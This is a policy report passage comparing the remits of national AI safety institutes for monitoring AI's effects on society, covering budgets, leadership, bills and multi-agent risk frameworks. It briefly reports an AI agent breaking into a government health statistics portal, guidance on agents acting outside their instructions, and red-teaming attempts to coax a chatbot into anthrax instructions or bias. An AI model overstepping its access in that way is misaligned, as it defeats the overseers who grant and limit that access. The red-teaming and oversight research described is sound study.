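Rao and colleagues defined the last category as measuring "system properties that have wide downstream impacts", not as society-wide monitoring. They confined the report to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly. They said they excluded societal indicators, broader economic trends and the diffusion of models to keep the task tractable.

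For example, many employers might use one AI system to rank job applicants. Under the large-scale category, a monitor could check whether the system keeps putting the same kind of applicant at the bottom, since a fault repeated across employers could shut people out of an entire occupation. Finding out what proportion of a country's vacancies such systems fill, and whether managers ever depart from the ranking, would require measuring the labor market, which the report excludes. Rao and colleagues thus cover the large-scale impacts a system may cause, but not the tracking of changes in society itself.

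That is a reasonable limit for a first report, and several of the problems they collected would also affect anyone monitoring AI's effects on society. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure. AI incident databases use different criteria, so combining them could mislead. Detailed records of use are more informative than summaries but reveal more about individuals. Patterns found in one developer's data may not hold for another's products, a caution that Rao and colleagues took from the researchers behind Clio, a tool for studying how people use AI. The same problem would arise in estimating a country's reliance on AI from one company's logs.

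NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists a shortage of research on feedback loops between people and AI and a lack of agreed measures for benefits to humans. Both gaps matter particularly for human influence. A feedback loop might begin when a caseworker finds that an AI system is usually right and stops checking it. The system then receives fewer corrections, its record looks better, and the agency gives it more cases. This would look like success in ordinary performance figures. If researchers cannot yet measure the loop in one office, they will take longer still to develop a national indicator of it.

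Rao and colleagues recorded experts' views but did not set out a monitoring program or settle who should monitor, how often, and for what purpose. Merlin Stein of AISI was among the outside reviewers, so the two institutes have at least exchanged ideas on the subject. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time the report appeared.

### NIST's other work on people and society

The Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of NIST, has a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In its March presentation, NIST described ARIA as a source of tools that organizations can use to evaluate their own systems and judge the positive or negative impacts of deploying them. ARIA comes closer to research on social effects than NIST's other AI programs, but the presentation describes it as studying individual organizations' systems. A hospital might therefore learn how an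 AI tool affects care on its wards without anyone learning how AI is changing health care nationally.

The laboratory also works on tools to help forensic examiners recognize deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made with AI. NIST wants these tools to be reliable enough for use in court. This work bears on trust in institutions, but the program aims to validate tools. Surveying whether jurors still believe recordings would be a separate project.

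Other work concerns the economy. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to bring together companies, public bodies and researchers to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular industries. By March 2026 NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity. It and the White House science office were also holding discussions on what stops organizations from adopting AI in health care, finance and education. The results could help a monitor of society see which tasks AI has taken over, but they would reveal little about who gains from the extra output or who still makes the decisions. Most federal work on AI and jobs happens elsewhere.

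The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. In March, NIST still listed the revision as future work. American officials could study the spread of misinformation even if the framework didn't mention it, but the instruction makes clear which social effects the administration does not want NIST to emphasize.

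### The center in 2026

The center receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget and only about twice the most AISI could have spent on its 20 grants for research on AI and society.

Some larger figures are for NIST's AI spending as a whole, which also covers the Information Technology Laboratory's programs and NIST's own use of AI. Others are proposals. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to write the center into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year. A House bill would authorize $20 million, but an authorization only permits Congress to provide money later.

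The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 it got a new director, whom the government fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. Meanwhile, the White House has become more involved with the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that, around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. By October 12 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

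The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on November 8 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. The change will probably strengthen the emphasis on competition in the center's remit. Jay Clayton, whom Trump named in October to coordinate AI policy, has the task of maintaining American leadership in the technology.

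### What the center stopped publishing

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST's own pages complicate this account:

- The center completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on July 8, as recorded in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*.
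- Its news list has an entry on the next version, GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14. The entry is undated but stands below the guidance of October.
- In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two federal security agencies. This gives developers ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions.
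- On November 24, after the Associated Press story, it requested comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until February 22, 2027.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on November 2 from cybersecurity staff in a separate NIST program. The report was based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

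The center was clearly still issuing guidance, so "stopped publishing" is too strong if it means everything. It may be right about the model reports that Congress asked about. The three models named in the center's 2026 news entries, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two GLM versions, are all Chinese, which would fit a halt that mainly affected American models. But the list also has an entry on joint work with AISI that summer, so even this is uncertain. The halt's implications for the center's independence are separate from the question of its remit, but any interruption is a bad sign for monitoring. A test result can still be published six months late, but a quarterly indicator that misses two quarters has a gap that nobody may be able to fill.

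The November draft comes closest to covering research on people because it discusses "uplift", which usually means how much better someone performs a task with AI's help. To measure uplift, researchers might give two groups the same difficult problem, let only one use a model, and compare the results. Such studies examine a person using a model, which is the second level that Weidinger and colleagues describe. A center skilled in uplift studies would have some of the staff needed for research on reliance, though uplift studies don't follow participants after the session ends.

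### The bills to put the center into law

Lutnick could rename and redirect the center by announcement because its remit came from his department. Two 2026 bills would give the center a basis in statute. They are the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, and a rewritten House bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

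| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the center | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main task | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems | Measure AI risks, including risks to national and economic security |
| Release of information | Companies' confidential material stays private; the director may release aggregated data | The director may publish evaluations; companies' information needs their consent |
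| Regulatory power | No new enforcement powers | None |
| Nearest approach to society-wide effects | A list of occupations for AI training | "Economic security risks" |

The Senate bill gives the center 17 functions, none of which is to monitor AI's effects on society. Most concern testing, security and standards. The center would also work with the labor secretary to list occupations in which the country needs training to develop and deploy AI. This would require some knowledge of the labor market, but not a count of the workers AI displaces. The center would develop methods for detecting AI-generated content, but would not have to measure how much of it people see. It might hear about social concerns from a consortium it would have to consult every quarter, whose members would include civil society groups and users of AI.

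The House bill leaves more room because it does not define "economic security". In Washington the term often refers to supply chains and foreign competition, and the bill's examples of risk are cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But a director could argue that a sudden collapse in white-collar employment threatens the country's economic security. The bill would also let the director take any other action needed to carry out the center's activities, which include measuring AI risks. A slow loss of influence over government would be harder to fit into either phrase, and a director could ignore both subjects without breaching any duty.

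The House bill would require one kind of monitoring. The director would have to assess whether AI developers were adopting voluntary standards, and follow trends in AI development in the United States and in rival countries. These facts again concern a whole industry or country, so testing a single model cannot supply them, and Congress would again want them for security and competition.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, but the section creating it would expire five years after becoming law. Five years may be long enough to improve model testing, since models change every few months, but a body monitoring human influence would spend much of that time establishing a baseline.

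## Mandates in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia also have AI safety institutes, which work with AISI and the US center through an international network. Australia's institute is responsible for monitoring how AI affects society. Japan's institute lists social impact among its subjects, Canada's funds some research on it, and Singapore's helps test how models behave in different languages and cultures. South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis, but its mandate less clearly allows work on AI's social effects.

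### Canada's office and its research program

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 as an office of the federal industry department. The office uses the abbreviation CAISI, as the US center did until this year. According to the Government of Canada's 2024 *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, the office coordinates policy and handles international work. Its research has two streams. In one, researchers propose projects to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which distributes federal money. The government directs the other, and the institute can draw on the National Research Council, the main federal research organization.

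The Canadian AI Safety Institute's stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. It names two kinds of risk. One is synthetic content (text, images or recordings made with AI), which criminals can use for impersonation and fraud. The other is AI systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight".

That last phrase concerns the behavior of particular systems, much like the British government's definition of loss of control, although it sounds close to structural disempowerment. The phrase would not cover a benefits office that left every decision to a system it could still inspect and switch off.

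The research program has a wider scope than the office. CIFAR describes its subject as the "technical and social-impact challenges of AI Safety" and intends to cover short-term and long-term risks. The program's co-directors told Mark Lowey in early 2025 that they planned to spend their C$27 million first on known and emerging risks, and to address later the possibility that AI much more intelligent than humans could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

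This choice does not rule out research on the loss of human influence. Canadian researchers could measure the everyday steps that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and treat them as present-day risks, without taking a position on where they lead.

By January 2026 the program had awarded C$2.4 million, according to Krista Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). This includes ten grants from June 2025 for what the Government of Canada calls high-risk, high-reward projects, some on combating misinformation. Like AISI's awards for research on AI and society, the awards would lead to monitoring only if someone paid to repeat the measurements. The institute's mandate would allow that but does not require it.

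### Social impact in the Japanese institute's scope

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a government-related organization in which 12 ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

This structure could help with monitoring, because tracking human influence would require records from several parts of government, such as the tax, employment and benefits offices. A body that already brings ministries together could probably get those records more easily than a branch of one department.

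The Japan AI Safety Institute has included society in its scope almost from the beginning. Its *About AISI* (2024), published four months after the institute opened, puts social impact first in the list of issues from which the institute chooses its work. Slides published in August 2025 list five such issues: social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The institute sets its scope "flexibly" in light of global trends, so its staff could begin measuring social impact without a new mandate, or ignore the subject for years.

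In its 2024 annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote that AI affects society, employment and culture. When it described the issues that AI safety covers, the institute mentioned the security of AI systems, governance, law, intellectual property and personal data, but not employment or culture, which are both important to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. This suggests that the institute saw employment and culture more as reasons to take AI seriously than as things for it to measure.

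The institute also said in 2024 that it was "not an R&D organization". It conducts surveys, examines evaluation methods, develops standards and collects information from industry and universities, and it leaves much of the research to partners. A list of partners' projects from the Japan AI Safety Institute in September 2025 includes three that bear on people:

- The National Institute of Informatics had a large human evaluation experiment on AI safety.
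- The same institute was building a dataset on disinformation and misinformation in social media.
- RIKEN, a national research institute, was developing methods of machine guidance to make decisions fairer.

The first may have less to do with society than its title suggests, because "human evaluation" in AI research normally means having people judge a model's answers, which tests the model rather than its effects on people. The social media dataset is more promising. If researchers collected posts by the same rules every year, they could estimate whether false content was becoming more common, though they would need other evidence to show that anyone believed it.

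### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The institute opened in November 2024, shortly before the National Assembly passed a general law on AI, the AI Basic Act. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that would research and analyze risks to AI safety and cooperate with others. The act came into force on January 22, 2026, with what Chung (2026) describes as a one-year grace period.

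Article 12 of the Korean law covers the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, English edition, 2026). The ministers responsible for the British and American institutes have renamed and redirected them by announcement, but a Korean minister has to work within the article. A later section considers how much protection such a law provides.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI policies, says the institute's purpose is to protect citizens' "lives, bodies and property from AI risks". That covers much more than weapons and hacking, since a faulty AI diagnosis or a badly driven autonomous bus also endangers life. The description fits society-wide effects less well. Workers who lose their bargaining power have not lost property in the ordinary sense, and citizens whose ministry no longer listens to them may still be safe and well off.

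It is also somewhat unclear whether the institute may monitor AI systems after their release. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urged South Korea to amend Article 12 so that the institute could test models in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings. The amendment would be needed only if the article did not already clearly authorize this work. Even with the amendment, the institute would mainly record AI's failures, not a gradual loss of influence.

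The act addresses social harm mostly through duties on organizations that develop or use "high-impact" AI. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation, this category includes systems that assess schoolchildren, and the government can add other areas that significantly affect safety or basic human rights. The organizations have to assess their own systems, keep documents and report risks. If officials combined those reports, they would have a rough record of where AI is used in decisions about people. But each report covers only one system, and someone would still have to find out how much its users rely on its output.

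Two other parts of the act might be better suited than Article 12 to monitoring AI's effects on society. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center to support policymaking. The science minister may also draw up a national AI plan every three years, after consulting other ministries and local governments. A recurring plan gives officials a reason to repeat the same measurements. Every three years is often enough to track slow changes, but perhaps not changes in the labor market if AI keeps improving at its current pace.

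### Singapore's tests across languages and cultures

Singapore built its institute around an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The Singapore AISI describes the center as leading the country's research on "trust technologies, including AI safety". Two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), fund the center (IMDA, 2026). In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) puts the institute's annual budget at about A$11 million.

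IMDA has broader responsibilities than the institute. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveler" that tries to ensure that digital technology leaves no one behind. It says it therefore considers AI governance together with the economy and society. Because IMDA has a social mission and already works alongside the safety institute, an official who wanted to monitor AI's effects on society would not have to give the task to a university research center.

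In the 2024 challenge that IMDA reported on, participants tried to provoke models into showing bias and stereotypes. Partners in different Asian countries each tested models in English and in a local language. The IMDA summary pairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with Chinese, for example, and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras with Hindi. The stereotypes varied from place to place. An IMDA official told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*) that race may be more prominent in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere.

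Testers working only in English, with Western ideas of prejudice, would have missed some of this. The result also supports Weidinger and colleagues' point about context. But the challenge measured what models produced and did not follow the people who read such answers, so it cannot show whether AI is spreading a stereotype or only repeating one.

In 2026 the organizers moved from testing models to testing applications, where citizens most often come into contact with AI, and found that the systems' weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English. Because of the change, nobody could compare the two rounds to see whether stereotyping had become more or less common. Choosing a new subject every two years is sensible for testing, since earlier weaknesses may already have remedies, but building an indicator would have required repeating the 2024 exercise.

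### Australia's mandate to monitor AI in use

The Australian government announced its institute on November 25, 2025, two years after the British one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, shows how officials planned it. The institute is a branch of the department, with A$29.8 million over four years and ongoing funding of A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It has no statutory powers, enforces no rules and does not advise the public.

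Officials gave the institute three functions. It monitors and analyzes AI's abilities, risks and "real-world impacts". It shares evidence with agencies and regulators, tracks their responses, and helps ensure that nobody overlooks a risk or harm. It also works with experts and governments in Australia and abroad on how to govern AI. One of its four teams, Emerging AI Risks, handles "downstream" harms, which arise once people are using AI, and developments further "upstream". The other three evaluate models, advise agencies on risk, and manage relations with regulators.

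Australia's AI Safety Institute has the clearest commitment to society-wide monitoring in any of the five mandates. It says that it monitors how Australians use AI in their society and economy, and that it will learn about the actual effects on "families, communities, businesses and society more broadly". Unlike the US center's interest in foreign AI, this commitment does not depend on an adversary. It would also cover effects other than accidents and crimes, such as a steady fall in the number of decisions that people make for themselves.

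The second function also matters, because monitoring achieves little if no one acts on the findings. An Australian official who noticed that welfare officers had stopped checking an AI system's recommendations could tell the responsible agency and record whether it acted. The institute's planners seem to have taken monitoring seriously from the start. In November 2025 they reported that the basic elements of harm monitoring were already in place, but they did not expect to be able to test the most advanced models themselves until the end of April 2026. AISI, by contrast, started with testing and later added a program to monitor society.

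Ministers have emphasized testing. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister responsible for technology, described the country's institute as "a national testing capability" and said it was not a think tank. He began by asking whether humans would remain in control of what AI does, and said that AI extends human decision-making, whereas earlier machines extended human strength.

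Charlton then divided AI safety into two "horizons". The near horizon includes chatbots that are unsafe for children, harmful surveillance of workers, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. He described these as familiar work for regulators. The far horizon includes autonomous systems, biological risks, AI systems with unintended goals, and chatbots that influence what millions of people believe at once. He presented the institute as the government's way of understanding the far-horizon risks.

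Structural disempowerment has features of both horizons. It would advance through everyday decisions about staffing and services, which belong to the near horizon, but its consequences could be as large as any in the far one. A consumer regulator would see many separate, lawful uses of AI, and a team looking for dangerous models might find none. An institute with Australia's written mandate could examine both the uses and the models. The Australian institute's head, Kate Conroy, may intend to do so. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, reports that Conroy told the same forum of plans to address immediate harms, particularly to marginalized and vulnerable people, as well as risks from the most advanced AI.

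The institute may not have enough money for all this. Its funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, roughly two-thirds of Singapore's figure, though Weatherall gives a slightly lower total than the department does. Weatherall also notes that Britain allocated AISI about A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Speakers at the forum called for a much larger Australian budget. An annual national survey of thousands of people would take a noticeable share of the institute's money and might compete with model testing for funds.

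#### The institute's first publication

On August 10, 2026, the Australian institute issued its first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which it had commissioned from Gradient Institute, a separate Australian research organization. The paper deals with AI agents that belong to different organizations and interact with one another.

The problem resembles the one AISI saw in trading agents. Charlton compared it to a traffic jam that forms even though every driver obeys the rules. There may be no single organization that can see or control the whole system.

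According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), Gradient Institute sorted deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of governance between the agents. For example, if a supermarket chain's stock agent sends orders to the chain's own delivery agent, one management is responsible for both, which is singular governance. If the stock agent negotiates with regular suppliers' agents under rules the companies have agreed on, governance is federated. If it buys from an unknown seller's agent on the internet, it is in an open environment, where the two sides may share no rules.

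For each tier, Gradient Institute examined what could go wrong, which controls might help and who could apply them. It also identified gaps where no one can currently act, which matter for human influence. In the supermarket's own system, a manager can stop a bad order. In an open market of agents, a manager can withdraw one agent but cannot stop the others, and a regulator may not know that they are interacting.

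The report analyses possible failures and does not measure effects on society. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it as a technical framework that maps selected risks and controls. GovTech Review's summary mentions no survey of companies, experiment with people or count of the agents in use. The report extends the analysis in an earlier Gradient Institute report, on agents under common governance, to new settings. The institute with the broadest mandate therefore began by studying how AI systems might behave together, much as a testing body would.

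The institute could still base an indicator on the framework. Each year, it could ask a sample of companies what share of their purchases agents make in each tier, and how many of those purchases a person reviews. If purchases moved steadily from the supervised tiers to the open one, people would be losing the ability to intervene, even if prices were stable and nobody complained. Companies might regard these details as confidential, and the institute has no power to compel them to answer.

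Its other main project, with the national science agency CSIRO, examines how people can supervise and check highly capable AI systems at scale. This research could show what effective oversight requires, but not how many Australian organizations practice it.

On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal in June. According to the Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), developers of the most advanced AI would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. These duties concern developers and their models. If the regulator handles most of the incident work, the institute may have more time for AI's everyday effects, but the two bodies will also compete for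 the same few specialists.

### The five mandates compared

| Country | Footing | Host and resources | Room for work on society | Closest output or project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Government decision; no statutory powers | Branch of the industry department; A$29.8 million over four years | Explicit task of monitoring AI's effects on families, communities, businesses and society | Framework of risks from interacting AI agents |
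| Canada | Government decision | Office in the industry department; about A$50 million over five years, by Weatherall's estimate | Synthetic content and human oversight; "social-impact challenges" in the CIFAR program | Research grants, some on misinformation |
| Japan | Joint body of 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations | Secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Social impact is one of five subjects it may choose | Partners' dataset on disinformation in social media |
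| Singapore | Publicly funded research center | Nanyang Technological University; about A$11 million a year | Research on trust technologies; IMDA has a separate social mission | IMDA's tests for stereotypes and weak safeguards in several languages |
| South Korea | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory | Protection of lives, bodies and property | Joint tests of models with other institutes |

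Institutes with broad mandates have not so far measured AI's effects on society broadly. Australia and Japan have the most room to study society, but Singapore's work, under a more narrowly described mandate, has probably gone furthest in showing how AI's effects could differ between groups of people. A basis in law does not necessarily bring a broader mandate either, since South Korea wrote its institute into law and gave it one of the narrower purposes.

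### The international network and its new name

All five countries were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, along with Britain, the United States, France, Kenya and the European Commission. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

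The network's new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024, its members set out to advance AI safety in general. The new name describes a method instead of a goal. In principle, the network is no less suited to studying society, because economists and sociologists also measure things, and "advanced AI measurement" could include measuring how many people depend on advanced AI.

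The members have interpreted it more narrowly. In February 2026, before an AI summit in India, they reported on their San Diego discussions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network had concentrated on the science behind AI evaluation. The members published a list of agreed practices and unsettled questions, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes as guidance on measuring AI capabilities.

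They continued this work at a meeting in Seoul, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The resulting guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable tests. In an automated evaluation, a program gives a model a large set of questions or tasks, and software, often another model, scores the results. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. It requires no human participants, so most such tests belong to the first of Weidinger and colleagues' levels, the model on its own.

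The network's joint tests follow the same pattern. Members have compared ways of testing general-purpose models, checked how AI performs in different languages, and assessed the risk that agents will leak data, assist fraud or create security problems. For the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), participants from eight countries and the European Union examined how well models' safeguards worked, how good their refusals were, and how reliably evaluators judged the answers across languages.

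### Whether the network could compare countries

Comparing countries would help separate AI's effects from those of other changes that happen as it spreads. If trust in public services fell in Australia, the cause might be AI or a scandal. If trust fell at about the same stage of AI adoption in six countries with different politics, AI would be a more likely explanation.

The network has some relevant experience, because its multilingual tests raised problems similar to those of an international survey. Researchers who ask people in ten countries whether they "rely" on a chatbot must find words that mean the same in Japanese, French and Swahili, and check that interviewers classify the answers consistently. But people are harder to study than models. Any institute can put a thousand versions of a question to the same model, whereas a survey needs a separate representative sample in each country,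 and some people will refuse to take part.

Official records would be even harder to compare. Members might want to compare how often officials overrule AI recommendations on welfare claims, but one country's software might only rank the claims while another's drafts the whole decision. If Australian officials overruled 10 percent of recommendations and Canadian officials 3 percent, the Canadians might be less careful, or they might have better software or easier claims. The trend within each country would be more informative than the difference between them, as long as neither country changed its definitions.

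The members also have unequal access to such records. Japan's institute could approach 12 ministries and agencies through its own structure, but a research center in a Singaporean university would have to ask the government for data as an outsider. The network could probably agree on definitions and a few survey questions. It is not equipped to produce statistics, and the program its members have chosen for 2026 gives them little practice in producing them.

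A few members could start without the rest. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and information about risks. Charlton, describing these agreements, mentioned human influence and societal resilience among the British priorities that middle powers should tackle together. The three governments could choose one indicator, such as how often officials overrule AI, and collect it for several years before asking the other members to join. Testing would still come first under the agreements as Charlton described them. AISI would also have to return to questions about dependence, for which it seemed to be recruiting less by mid-2026.

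## The case for monitoring society from inside a safety institute

The case for having an AI safety institute monitor AI's effects on society rests on five arguments, which concern lead time, access to data, staff, a gap between government departments, and the institute's purpose. Nobody seems to have set out all five together. AISI came closest in its 2025 plan for societal resilience, and ministers, a former adviser and outside researchers have made most of the remaining arguments.

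Researchers on structural disempowerment have said more about what to measure than about who should measure it. In the longer version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political measures of human influence, but they do not assign the work to any institution. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence humans retain, but does not say who should track them either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) does give the institutes a task, but it is to study how extra computing power and added tools make a model more capable. Much of the case for having safety institutes monitor society therefore comes from AISI and people close to it, who might be expected to favor a larger role for it.

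### 1. Lead time

1. Some effects of AI are impossible to measure unless somebody recorded how things stood beforehand.
2. An institute that tests models before their release learns what they can do earlier than almost anyone else in government.
3. It can therefore say which measurements to start while there is still time.

AISI has access to some models before their release. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it (quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the government was building the capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

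Suppose a test showed that a new model could handle a benefits claim from start to finish. AISI could then advise the benefits ministry to record at once how accurately its caseworkers decide claims without AI. Two years later, once every office used the model, nobody could collect that baseline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical study that depended on such a baseline. Three months after a clinic introduced AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without it had dropped by 6 percent.

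The head start may be less useful than it seems, because a model's abilities are only a rough guide to its effects. Bengio and colleagues note that tests on real work tasks can indicate which occupations AI will affect, but may not reliably predict what will happen to jobs or pay. Adoption is also slow in much of the economy. In the United States, reported use ranged from 18 percent in the information sector to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture. A statistical office that first saw a model on the day of its release would still have time to prepare for most of the model's effects.

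Some effects arrive quickly. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had declined by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. But researchers could measure this afterwards because the platform had kept records. Lead time matters most for things that nobody routinely records, such as unaided skill or how often officials reject a machine's advice. Even for these, AISI could tell another body what to record and let it do the measuring.

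### 2. Access

1. AI developers hold the most detailed records of how people use AI.
2. AISI already has agreements with several developers and deals with them regularly.
3. A public body without those relationships would find the records harder to obtain.

Researchers depend heavily on companies for information about AI's effects on society. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people, but outsiders cannot check the estimate or find out whether the share is rising. The best available estimates of AI adoption by country come largely from Microsoft's data on Windows users. Bengio and colleagues list limited access to real conversations among the main obstacles to research on how AI affects people's autonomy.

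However, permission to test a model does not include permission to read its users' conversations. A developer can let AISI test a model without exposing customer data, but usage records contain people's medical worries and business secrets. AISI would have to negotiate separately for those records, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that even its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

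Foreign governments can also disrupt access to AI models. In June 2026, according to a University of Surrey paper, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on July 1. The paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts.

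Good relations with developers may also compromise an institute's independence. In the *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued that safety evaluation for military uses of AI "must be insulated from industry partnerships". The same concern would apply to a monitor that had to ask a company each year for data on how dependent its customers had become. The access argument therefore depends on whether an institute in that position can publish unwelcome findings, which a later section examines.

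### 3. Staff

1. Monitoring AI's effects requires people who understand both the models and research on human behavior.
2. Few public bodies employ such people, and hiring them is difficult.
3. AISI already employs them.

AISI's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its societal teams have collected data from the internet, designed experiments on how people use AI, and worked out how someone might exploit a system.

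In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, explains why other departments would struggle to recruit the people AISI hires. Civil service promotion is rigid, and security clearance can exclude experts who have not lived in Britain for long. Standard practices such as hiding applicants' names and using fixed interview panels can make rare technical talent harder to spot. AISI avoided some of these problems by piloting a faster approval process for specialist hires.

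The scarcity of experts is also a reason to keep them testing models. When The Star's reporter visited in May 2026, four of AISI's experts were trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. If one of them spent the next year designing a survey of local councils, AISI would have one fewer person looking for that kind of weakness. AISI may also be able to share its expertise without doing the monitoring itself, since more than 400 civil servants have taken training that Wallich developed there with a colleague.

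The argument also assumes that people who are good at studying models, or at studying individuals who use them, will be good at measuring a whole population. A later section covers the evidence on whether this is true.

### 4. The gap between departments

1. A loss of human influence would be spread across work, welfare, justice, education and the media.
2. Each department measures what it needs for its own policies.
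3. Small losses in every area could therefore add up to a large one that no department had the job of noticing.

Wallich makes a similar point about AI in government, where small gaps do not look like a problem until they accumulate. He says AI already shapes decisions on health care, welfare and taxes, often before anyone has explicitly approved its role, and he fears a gradual loss of visibility and control. The AI Security Institute gave a similar reason for its own work on society, writing that government has a "unique role" in studying questions that others might not take up.

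The effort to monitor AI's effects on society is small outside government. *Tracking AI Influence*, a personal website, collects measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state with structural disempowerment in mind, but its owner could stop updating it at any time.

Rishi Sunak, prime minister when AISI opened, had promised that it would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. After AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies how data and AI affect society, was disappointed by the change.

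In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the government still lacked ways to measure whether its oversight of AI was working (summarized in Horton 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). A department may require an official to approve every automated decision, but if nobody measures how often the official disagrees, the rule may not preserve any human influence.

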